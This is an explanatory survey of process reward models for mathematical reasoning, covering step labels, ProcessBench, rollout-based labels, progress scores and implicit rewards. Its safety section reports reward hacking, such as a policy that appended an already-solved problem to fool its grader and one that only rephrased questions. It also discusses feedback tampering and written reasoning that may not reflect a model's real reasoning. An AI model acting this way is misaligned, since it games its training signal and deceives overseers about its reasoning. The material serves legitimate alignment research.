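It is debatable whether final-answer checks or the large PRM's whole-solution verdicts are the fairer baseline for step labels. For solution B, the final-answer check gives 1 and an accurate large PRM gives 0. Step labels therefore have two benefits over final-answer checks, rejecting solutions like B and locating the errors, but only the second over the large PRM's verdicts. Lightman and colleagues prefer the large PRM's verdicts as the baseline because they think MATH may exaggerate the problem of right answers from wrong reasoning, but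 they invite readers to decide for themselves. However, those verdicts summarise judgements of steps, so they are hardly outcome supervision in the usual sense. Step labels beat both baselines, so the choice affects only the size of their advantage.

The same experiment may explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference. Small models trained on few step labels also performed about as well as those trained on many outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues estimate that labelling persuasive wrong solutions, instead of randomly chosen ones, reduced the number of step labels needed by a factor of about 2.6.

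### Finding the first wrong step

Best-of-N results show whether a PRM selects right answers, but not whether it finds errors. ProcessBench tests error-finding directly. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve open language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model being tested has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. For the running example, the right responses are "none" for solution A, the second step for B and the third for C. To test a PRM, Zheng and colleagues take the first step it scores below a threshold as its answer.

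The benchmark's F1 score combines two accuracies. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts, then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that accepts every solution finds no errors, so its F1 is 0. In results listed by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 90.5% of sound Omni-MATH solutions but found only 28.2% of the errors, which gives an F1 of 43.0.

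Zheng and colleagues also found at least one wrong step in many solutions that reached the right answer. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. This suggests that solutions like B become more common as problems get harder, and that final-answer labels are therefore less reliable on problems harder than those in MATH. However, the solutions came from 2024 models, and the annotators counted missing conditions and justifications as errors, so some of these solutions may contain no false statement.

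The table lists average and separate F1 scores from Zheng and colleagues, Nikulkov, and Zhang and colleagues. GPT-4o and o1-mini, both OpenAI models from 2024, did the task from a prompt alone, without special training.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikulkov's 8B model, final-answer labels only | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
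| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| GenPRM-7B | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Nikulkov's model matches the PRM800K model on easy problems but does much worse on hard ones. This fits Uesato and colleagues' warning that an ORM's ability to recognise good steps might be specific to simple mathematics. The PRM800K model was trained only on GPT-4's solutions, so its results on other models' solutions are evidence that step judgements generalise to new policies, though far from perfectly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this benchmark. In its tests, a PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1.

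No PRM in the table scores close to o1-mini, but Zhang and colleagues report that GPRM-14B scores higher than o1-mini (74.6 against 68.8) on PRMBench, another test of step errors. Their ProcessBench comparison includes no proprietary model newer than o1-mini, so it doesn't show how far current reasoning models have moved ahead.

### PRMs that write out their checks

GenPRM and GPRM are generative PRMs, which write an analysis of each step before giving a verdict. For 500 − 40, such a model could write that 2 × 25 is 50 and then reject the line. The extra computation may improve the judgement but takes longer, as with critics that write out their reasoning.

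GPRM analyses whether a step is valid in itself, whether it agrees with earlier steps, whether later steps use it reasonably, and whether it still serves the original problem. Zhang and colleagues first trained GPRM to imitate a stronger model's analyses of solutions into which they had inserted errors. Reinforcement learning on hard cases from PRM800K then raised the 4-billion-parameter version's score on ProcessBench from 72.3 to 74.3. Although GPRM's training data were mathematical, the 14-billion-parameter version found the earliest error in 54.0% of records of AI agents at work, compared with 45.0% for a debugging system based on GPT-4.1.

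Generative PRMs need written analyses as training data, but PRM800K contains only labels. Rahman and colleagues' method, ScalePRM, produces the analyses without human annotators or reference answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checked every solution 16 times. The team labelled each step by majority vote across the 16 checks and kept one written check per solution that agreed with the vote on every step. They then trained the 14-billion-parameter model on about 63,000 of these examples.

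Voting improved the labels. On 788 steps that the researchers annotated themselves, single checks matched their labels 76% of the time, and the vote of 16 checks matched 89% of the time. If every check had a 76% chance of being right on every step, and the errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the checker tends to repeat its mistakes on the same steps, and more votes would not correct those mistakes.

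The better labels raised the PRM's ProcessBench score from 63.9 to 67.5. Surprisingly, a PRM whose checker had seen the reference answer scored slightly lower, at 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker who knows the answer tends to accept flawed steps in solutions that reach it and reject sound steps in solutions that miss it. In the running example, such a checker might pass 500 − 40 in solution B and fail 360 + 90 in solution C.

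All these scores are for a version that gives its verdicts without explanation. The version that writes out its reasons scored slightly lower, at 65.7, but was a better reward for reinforcement learning. The policy trained with it averaged 41.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.0% for the version without reasons and 38.0% for training on true final answers. A PRM that is better at finding the first error is therefore not necessarily a better reward, just as accuracy on preference benchmarks is a poor guide to usefulness in training. In these runs, the reward was only the PRM's final verdict on the whole solution, so the gain did not come from separate scores for each step.

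### The safety argument for process supervision

Lightman and colleagues argue that supervising steps is safer than supervising outcomes. Outcomes are an imperfect proxy for what developers want, so a policy may learn to get good outcomes by unacceptable means. Step labels reward reasoning that people endorse and make it easier to follow. Uesato and colleagues add that step labels remove an incentive to tamper with feedback. An assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction could earn more reward by steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action on its own merits, later changes in the user's preferences do not raise the reward for the action that caused them. Lightman and colleagues also found that their PRM performed better than the ORM, so developers would not have to give up performance for safety.

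The argument depends on people being able to recognise good steps. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this can require much more knowledge than judging results. For example, a program can measure a chip's power consumption, but only an expert can judge the decisions behind its layout. Even experts can find steps hard to judge. ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and access to reference solutions, yet Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on the location of the error only 47.8% of the time.

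Even a correct judgement of a step covers only the text the policy wrote. Uesato and colleagues caution that this text may not represent the network's internal reasoning, especially where deception is possible. A policy could learn to write steps that people approve of while something else determines its answer.

During training, the reward usually comes from a PRM rather than from people, and the PRM is also a proxy. Lightman and colleagues' model accepted a solution that counted five ways for two people to exchange balls of the same colour when there were ten. Rahman and colleagues' policy exploited a cruder weakness by appending an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM graded that problem instead and gave full marks. Accuracy fell almost to zero until the team enforced a strict answer format.

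Protection against tampering also depends on how training uses the scores. Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode, so a step was not rewarded for its effect on later scores. If an algorithm credits each step with the scores of all later steps, as one of Rahman and colleagues' methods does, the incentive to influence later judgements returns. It can also return if a rater approves a step because of its likely result, since the label then indirectly rewards the outcome.

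The evidence that step supervision does not reduce performance comes from mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. Uesato and colleagues expect good reasoning and good outcomes to diverge more in other fields, where, for example, manipulation can raise reported satisfaction. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) had language models judge their own work, showing them either the full reasoning or only the final answer. Seeing the reasoning improved their verdicts in mathematics and coding but made them much worse at judging whether an answer had followed its instructions. The paper attributes the decline to a gap between intent and execution.

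## Process reward models trained on rollouts

Step judgements are expensive to collect. Developers can instead label a step by how often rollouts from it succeed, which requires only the correct final answer. A PRM trained on these labels estimates the chance of success after a step, not whether the step is correct.

### The Math-Shepherd procedure

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of the method. It defines the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer". The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to rate a position by playing on from it many times. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH. Another model, the completer, then continued each solution eight times from the end of every step. This produced about 440,000 labelled solutions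 without people judging any of the steps.

If k of the N completions from a step reach the right answer, the step can get either of two labels:

soft label = k / N

hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 if k = 0

Wang and colleagues illustrate the labels with a problem that gives three roots of a fourth-degree polynomial p and asks for p(0) + p(4), which is 24. The first step of one solution correctly writes p as a product of four factors, but the solution ends with the answer 20, so its outcome label is 0. Two of three completions from that first step reach 24, so the step's soft label is 2/3 and its hard label is 1.

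The team trained its PRM on hard labels, which let the network predict one of two tokens without a new head. Soft labels worked about as well. When the PRM chose among 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it picked a correct one for 44.5% of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to their larger dataset and partly to PRM800K's use of solutions from GPT-4, which differ from the Llama model's.

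Rollouts can also label steps that nobody can read. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) applied the same two formulas to a model that reasons in six internal vectors instead of written lines. A judge can't check these vectors, but a program can count how often the model reaches the right answer from each one.

### A value function under another name

Each completion from a step succeeds with probability Q(s, a), the step's action value when the completer writes the rest. The share of completions that succeed, k/N, therefore equals Q(s, a) on average, so a network trained on these shares as soft labels learns action values. The per-token ORM learns the same quantity from whole sampled answers. VinePPO estimates it with nine rollouts per step, so labels based on eight rollouts are about as noisy as its estimates.

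The hard label has a different average, the probability that at least one completion succeeds:

1 − (1 − Q(s, a))^N

This is also an action value, but for a stronger policy that makes N attempts to finish the solution and keeps a correct one if it finds any. The table shows the average labels for the running example, assuming the example's policy is also the completer.

| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
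|---|---|---|---|
| Is the step correct? | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Average soft label | 0.80, 0.95, 1 | 0.50, 0.10, 1 | 0.60, 0.90, 0 |
| Average hard label, N = 8 | 1.00, 1.00, 1 | 1.00, 0.57, 1 | 1.00, 1.00, 0 |

The soft labels in solution B do not always reflect whether a line is correct. The first line is valid but lowers the chance of success from 0.65 to 0.50, and the last line is false but raises it from 0.10 to 1.

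Hard labels almost remove the penalty on the valid opening, but they mark more errors as correct. With eight completions, 500 − 40 gets a hard label of 1 57% of the time, compared with 34% with four. This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with the human labels on 86% of steps at N = 4, then became less accurate as N grew, apparently because more wrong steps were labelled correct. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as N grew.

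On difficult problems, valid steps can also get a hard label of 0. If the completer succeeds from a valid step only 5% of the time, all eight completions fail about two-thirds of the time, and the step is labeled 0.

A better completer reduces this second error but can make the first one worse. If the completer were the earlier policy that rechecks its work, 500 − 40 would almost always get a hard label of 1.

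Like other values, these scores can become outdated when the policy changes. Choosing among a 7-billion-parameter policy's MATH solutions with Math-Shepherd's PRM was more accurate than majority voting before reinforcement learning (37.3% against 35.1%) but less accurate afterwards (41.1% against 42.3%). The ORM also lost its lead over majority voting, so the cause may have been unfamiliar solutions rather than changed values.

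### Rollout, model and human labels compared

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how much the source of the labels matters. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, first trained a PRM on rollouts in the usual way and was disappointed with it. It then trained PRMs on three kinds of label: rollout labels, labels from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and human labels from PRM800K. The rollout and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions. The team also trained a PRM on Math-Shepherd's published data.

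In the best-of-8 test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks, and each PRM chose one. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen answers. It also shows the average F1 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model finds the first wrong step, and the two parts of the F1 score for Omni-MATH, the hardest collection in ProcessBench.

| Labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 | Omni-MATH errors found | Sound Omni-MATH solutions accepted |
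|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% |

The first three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The model trained on rollout labels was the best at choosing among finished solutions but the worst at finding errors, even though there were more than three times as many rollout labels as human labels.

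The ProcessBench difference is more convincing than the best-of-8 difference. The best-of-8 scores span only one point, the paper gives no error estimates for them, and all three PRMs did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2. Math-Shepherd's data came last on both tests, so rollout labels do not always help with selection. The 16-point gap on ProcessBench is much harder to attribute to chance. Part of it could arise because the human and rollout labels cover different solutions, but the model judge labelled the same solutions as the rollouts, and the PRM trained on its labels still scored 6.4 points higher.

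On GSM8K, where the problems are easy, the PRM trained on the team's rollouts had the highest F1 of the four, at 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, the rollout-trained PRM rejected almost half of the sound solutions. This is probably because completers often fail to reach the correct answer from valid steps in hard problems, so the training labels mark those steps as wrong. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data instead accepted nearly everything, so rollout labels do not always lead to the same kind of error.

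### Why selection and error-finding disagree

Best-of-8 scores only final answers. If a PRM correctly rejects solution B but picks a solution with a wrong answer instead, its best-of-8 score falls. Zhang and colleagues annotated solutions from their own policy that reached the correct answer. They found that flawed working is more common on harder problems, as Zheng and colleagues had found earlier.

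Some ProcessBench solutions reach the right answer but contain a mistake in the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 3.8% of these solutions on average, compared with 38.2% for the same model trained on PRM800K. Overlooking such errors does not lower a PRM's best-of-8 score, so developers who tune PRMs only for best-of-8 can end up with models that are poor at checking reasoning.

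Zhang and colleagues also looked at where PRMs give their lowest scores. Developers usually rate a whole solution by its lowest step score or by the product of all its step scores, so one very low score largely determines the rating. In four publicly available PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The team concludes that optimising for best-of-N has turned these PRMs into something close to ORMs.

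The pattern may have a simpler explanation for rollout-trained models. An accurate value function gives the last step of every wrong solution, such as C, a score of 0, the lowest possible. The lowest score in a solution should therefore fall on the last step about as often as the policy answers wrongly, even if nobody has optimised the PRM for best-of-N.

### Thresholds and filtering

With eight completions per step, a developer can require more than one success before accepting a step. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that both best-of-8 and ProcessBench results got worse as the threshold rose. The best rule was to reject a step only if all eight completions failed. In the running example, requiring at least five successes would reject 500 − 40 almost every time, but it would also reject B's valid opening 64% of the time.

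Hard and soft labels gave similar results on the team's full set of 3 million samples. The researchers then discarded every solution for which the rollouts and the model judge disagreed about where the first error was. With the remaining 1.5 million, hard labels were clearly better on both tests. The team argues that soft labels blur the distinction between correct and incorrect steps because many correct steps get labels below 1. Noise in the unfiltered labels had probably hidden this effect.

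In an earlier trial, filtering kept only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, but the resulting PRM found errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter drops a solution when the rollouts and the judge disagree about the first error, so it keeps solution B only when all eight completions from 500 − 40 happen to fail. The remaining labels therefore reflect correctness much more closely than unfiltered rollout labels do.

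The team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered hard labels, scored 67.6 in best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench. It beat majority voting and all the other PRMs in the table on both tests. This is good evidence that rollouts can help produce correctness labels if a judge checks them, but it doesn't show that unfiltered rollouts measure correctness.

### Combining step scores

Best-of-N selection needs one number per solution. Developers can multiply a judgement-trained PRM's scores, but a product of values has no clear meaning because each value already accounts for everything before it. The exact values for solution A multiply to 0.76, even though A is certainly right by the end. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for rollout-trained PRMs and the product or minimum for judgement-trained ones.

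Their detailed results support only half of this advice. With the PRM trained on PRM800K, best-of-8 accuracy was 65.6 using the minimum and 64.7 using the last score. The team's final PRMs also did better with the product or minimum on these problems. Results for rollout-trained PRMs were mixed. The last score was best for the team's model trained on Math-Shepherd's data (65.4, against 64.3 for the product). For Math-Shepherd's own PRM, it was slightly worse than the other methods (64.1, against 64.5 for the minimum), and for another rollout-trained PRM it was 1.8 points below the product.

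One possible reason is that real scores are not exact values. If the network misjudges the final step, an earlier low score may still be informative. The minimum also penalises some solutions that reach the right answer by luck, such as solution B, whose last value is 1 but whose minimum is 0.10.

### The case for scoring progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step score should measure neither correctness nor the chance of success. They assume that developers want right answers, so they judge a step score by whether search or training that uses it produces more of them. A policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer, and a score for correctness could suppress these. The argument would be much weaker for a developer who wants sound reasoning for its own sake.

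The chance of success after a step depends on both the quality of the step and how promising the prefix before it was. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best few. In their example, the search considers three possible next steps from each of two prefixes and keeps two of the results. One step lowers the chance of success from the first prefix by 0.05, and another raises it from the second by 0.20. If the prefixes started at, say, 0.65 and 0.25, the chances after these steps would be 0.60 and 0.45, so a search that ranks by chance of success would prefer the harmful step. In Setlur and colleagues' example, the search drops the second prefix altogether.

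A step's advantage is its action value minus the value of the prefix it extends. Advantages and action values therefore rank steps from the same prefix identically, and they can disagree only when a search compares steps from different prefixes. Even then, if the policy is about to finish both solutions, a step with an action value of 0.60 is more likely to succeed than one with 0.45. The argument for using advantages is that a search that can keep only a few prefixes should also explore those where the policy has just made progress. Setlur and colleagues accept that both considerations matter and add the two scores.

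"Rewarding Progress" (Setlur et al., 2024) argues that the advantage has to come from a different policy than the one being trained. Reinforcement learning on outcomes already weights each step by the policy's own advantage on average, so adding that advantage again only changes the size of the update. A policy that nearly always fails also has advantages close to zero. VinePPO improved training with the policy's own values by making the estimates less noisy, which is compatible with the claim about the average update.

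The proposed score therefore involves two policies. The base policy, π, is the one that developers want to improve, and the prover, μ, is a separate policy used to measure progress:

score = Qπ(s, a) + α Aμ(s, a)

Qπ is the action value under the base policy, Aμ is the advantage under the prover, and α sets the weight of progress. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a network trained to predict Aμ.

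### Choosing the prover

A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost any prefix, so its chance of success hardly changes from one step to the next, and its advantages are close to zero. The same is true of a very weak prover, which fails from almost every prefix. But a strong prover's action values are high even when the base policy merely restates the question. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a policy with a strong prover's action values, the policy learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

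Convenient provers include best-of-K versions of the base policy, which make K attempts and keep a correct one if there is one. If a perfect checker picks the answer, the chance of success rises from Q to 1 − (1 − Q)^K, the same formula that gives the average hard label. In the running example, the step 500 − 40 lowers the base policy's chance from 0.50 to 0.10, an advantage of −0.40. Under best-of-4, the chance falls from 0.94 to 0.34, and the advantage of −0.59 marks the error more clearly. Under best-of-32, the chance falls only from 1.00 to 0.97, so the advantage barely reflects the error.

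Setlur and colleagues support this reasoning with a theorem about how much one training update improves the base policy. The guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the base policy might take, and shrinks if the two disagree too strongly about which steps are good. A weaker prover can therefore improve a stronger base policy, as long as the prover's chance of success depends more on which step is taken than the base policy's does.

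The theorem assumes exact values and an idealised update that considers every possible step. The paper acknowledges that replacing advantages with action values makes no difference under those assumptions. The theorem therefore supports using a separate prover, while the preference for advantages is based on the beam-search argument and the experiments.

In a toy task, a policy had to write a ten-token sequence containing a hidden pattern and received a reward only if the whole pattern appeared. The policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates when trained with a prover of moderate strength, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. Provers that were too weak or too strong did not help.

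### Results in search and training

For the search experiments, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. Beam search guided by the combined score was more than 8 percentage points more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. The paper's figures for the savings in computation are inconsistent. The abstract gives a factor of 1.5 to 5, while the results section gives a factor of 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest, relative to best-of-128.

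The choice of prover mattered in the way the theory predicts. With the 2-billion-parameter model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the larger model itself.

Part of the benefit to the search may have come from correcting errors in the learned estimate of Qπ, in addition to any gain from exploring more. The combined score predicted whether the base policy would succeed from a partial solution more accurately than the learned Qπ alone, especially in early steps. No score could predict this better than an exact Qπ, so the learned version must have been inaccurate.

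In reinforcement learning, the combined score raised accuracy by more than 7 points over an outcome reward for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the updates. The abstract gives smaller gains of over 6 points and a factor of 5 to 6. The smallest model was the best prover for both sizes. Policies trained with the combined score also gave more varied answers. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter policy trained on outcomes alone solved fewer problems than the model had before any training on its own samples, while the policy trained with PAVs still solved more.

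The saving is measured in training updates and excludes the compute needed to build the PAV. For each base policy, Setlur and colleagues labelled more than 300,000 prefixes using 20 rollouts each, or about six million completions. The experiments used one mathematics dataset and limited answers to 512 tokens, which is short for a current reasoning model. They had no method for choosing a new prover as the base policy improved, though their fixed provers still helped after the base policy outperformed them.

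### Correctness, success and progress side by side

The table gives each score for four steps of the running example, with best-of-4 as the prover.

| | Correctness | Chance of success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Judgements of each step | Rollouts after the step | Prover's rollouts before and after the step |
| Depends on a policy? | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20 × 25 − 2 × 25 (valid) | 1 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
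| 500 − 40 (false) | 0 | 0.10 | −0.59 |
| 500 − 40 = 450 (false, but gives the right answer) | 0 | 1 | +0.66 |
| 360 + 90 (valid) | 1 | 0.90 | +0.03 |

All three scores are low for 500 − 40, but only the score for correctness is low for the last line of solution B. Changing the prover does not help, because a right answer raises the chance of success for any prover that might otherwise have failed.

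Zhang and colleagues hold that a PRM should score whether a step is correct, and they call a model that predicts future success a value model. Setlur and colleagues judge step scores by how well they help find correct answers. The first view suits a developer who wants to locate mistakes, and the second may suit one who wants to guide a search. Much of the dispute is therefore about how the score is used, although both sides present it as a question of what a PRM should measure.

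### When the scores agree

*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* gives a condition under which the three scores agree. It assumes an ideal policy that is much more likely to follow a correct prefix with a correct step than with a wrong one, and that reaches the right answer more often from correct prefixes than from wrong ones. The paper proves that the chance of success rises with each further correct step and falls with each further wrong one. Every correct step has a higher value than the prompt, and every wrong step has a much lower one.

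The proof uses the fact that the chance of success after a correct step is a weighted average of the chances after a correct and a wrong next step. The chance is higher after a correct next step than after a wrong one, so a correct next step raises the chance of success and a wrong one lowers it.

This treats all correct prefixes of the same length as equally promising, which the running example contradicts. All three openings are correct, but their values are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.60. They average to the prompt's value of 0.65, so they can't all be above it. The large gap between correct and wrong steps also shrinks if the policy is good at repairing its mistakes, like the earlier policy that rechecks its work.

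The ranking can still be useful as an approximation. The paper trains a PRM to reproduce the predicted order of the steps instead of classifying each step separately. When used to select among solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this PRM reached 51.4% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% for a PRM trained by classification.

### Hybrid scores

A search may need to score a partial solution both on whether it is sound and on where it is likely to lead. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of score. BiRM, a 2025 model, combines estimates of the correctness of the steps so far and the probability of future success. If we add the two ideal scores, the three openings of the running example get 1.80, 1.50 and 1.60, so the search can rank them even though all are correct. The finished solutions A, B and C get 2, 1 and 0, which places the lucky answer between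 the sound one and the wrong one.

Correctness is less useful as a measure for language models that act as agents, for example by navigating websites. Opening a page is usually neither correct nor incorrect in itself, but it may move the agent closer to its goal or further from it. AgentPRM, also from 2025, therefore scores an action by the chance of reaching the goal and the progress made towards it.

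### Scores from expert routing

A PRM can also learn from labels that measure none of these quantities. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from the internal workings of a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that assigns probabilities to them and sends each token to the few with the highest probabilities. The label for a step is higher if the router gives the selected experts a large share of the probability, especially at the start of the step, and lower if that share varies a lot within the step. The labels require no rollouts, answer key or judge. The team trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model to predict them from the text, so the PRM can score solutions written by any language model.

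To test their PRM, Deng and colleagues found the lowest-scoring step in a solution and had the policy rewrite everything from there. Across five policies and six benchmarks, their PRM had the best result or tied for it in all 30 combinations. On average, it beat the strongest competing PRM by 1.4 to 1.7 points, depending on the policy. One of the competing PRMs was trained on rollouts.

These results show that routing can indicate where another attempt is worthwhile, but they are weak evidence that it identifies errors. Routing did correlate with step quality, but other PRMs measured that quality, and at least one of them was trained on rollouts. The labels are also scaled within each solution, so even a flawless solution has steps with low labels. This means the labels can rank steps within a solution but can't be used to compare one solution with another.

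## Scores computed from a language model's own probabilities

Developers can compute a reward without a scoring head by comparing the probabilities that a trained language model and a reference policy give to the same answer. The reference policy is usually the model that training started from. The score, called an implicit reward, is high if the trained model gives the answer a higher probability than the reference does. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the score can also be split into a part for each step, even if the training labels covered only whole answers.

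### From a policy to a reward

The method comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who start from the usual goal of RLHF. The policy π should earn a high reward r without moving far from the reference policy π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over the policy's answers y to a prompt x. The KL divergence is the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the same answers, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes π for moving away from π_ref.

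To find the best policy, multiply the reference probability of every answer by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers. With this definition, the goal above equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy affects only the second term, which is at its best when π = π*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

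r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Suppose the running example's policy is the reference, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 1. The reference policy succeeds 65% of the time, so Z is 0.65e + 0.35, or about 2.12. The best policy multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1.28 and of each wrong answer by 0.47, so it succeeds 83% of the time. The logarithms of these factors are +0.25 and −0.75. Each equals the reward minus log Z, which is 0.75, so they differ by 1, just as the rewards do.

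Computing Z would require a sum over every possible answer, but the Bradley-Terry loss uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so Z cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the score in that loss with the log ratio and trains the language model directly on preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry model can. In the earlier example, solution B scored 0.8 higher than A. To match that difference at β = 1, the network has to make the ratio of B's probability to A's 2.2 times what it was under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 3,000.

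### Cutting the sum off at a prefix

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, turned this into a process reward model by stopping the sum early. For the first t tokens of an answer, the partial sum is

qₜ = β Σᵢ log [π(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁)], for i from 1 to t

A step's score is the partial sum after the step minus the partial sum before it. Training needs only labels for whole answers. It can use either DPO on pairs of answers or a cross-entropy loss in which σ of the full sum predicts whether the answer is correct. The team calls the resulting model an implicit PRM.

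A short calculation shows what the partial sum represents. Let r_θ be the network's score for a finished answer. Then exp(r_θ/β) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole answer, which is the ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the continuation. Averaged over the reference policy's continuations, the second ratio is Σ π_ref × (π/π_ref) = Σ π = 1. Therefore

qₜ = β log E[exp(r_θ/β)]

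where the average runs over the reference policy's continuations of the prefix. The formula holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It ties the scores of prefixes to the scores of finished answers, but does not guarantee that either is accurate.

### Is the partial sum a Q value?

The partial sum in Yuan and colleagues' formula is an exponential average of the outcome reward, often called a soft value, although they describe it as an "exact expectation", or Q value. The soft value exceeds the ordinary average whenever the continuations have different scores. If the reference policy gets a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the ordinary value is 0.5. The soft value is log(0.5e + 0.5), or 0.62, at β = 1, and 0.97 at β = 0.05, the setting they used.

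The table shows the soft values for solutions B and C, with rewards of 1 and 0. A network's partial sum starts from zero at the prompt, so at each step it would equal the table's entry minus the prompt's entry. Subtracting the prompt's entry doesn't change the differences between steps.

| Text so far | Chance of success | Soft value, β = 1 | Soft value, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.978 |
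| B: 20 × 25 − 2 × 25 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.965 |
| B: 500 − 40 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.885 |
| B: 450 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: 18 × 20 + 18 × 5 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.974 |
| C: 360 + 90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.995 |
| C: 440 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.05, the false step 500 − 40 lowers the score by only 0.08, whereas it lowers the ordinary value by 0.40. The last line of solution C lowers the score by 0.995. A step therefore gets a very low score only if it makes success almost impossible, and an error that the reference policy occasionally recovers from lowers the score only slightly.

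The optimism preserves the order of prefixes, because with these rewards the soft value always rises with the chance of success, but it changes the order of steps. At a small β, the step score is close to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success after the step to the chance before it. With β = 0.05, a step that raises the chance from 0.01 to 0.10 scores 0.115, and one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.80 scores 0.024, although their ordinary advantages are 0.09 and 0.30. The exact figures hold only for rewards of 0 and 1. In a trained network, the optimism depends on how widely its own scores vary relative to β.

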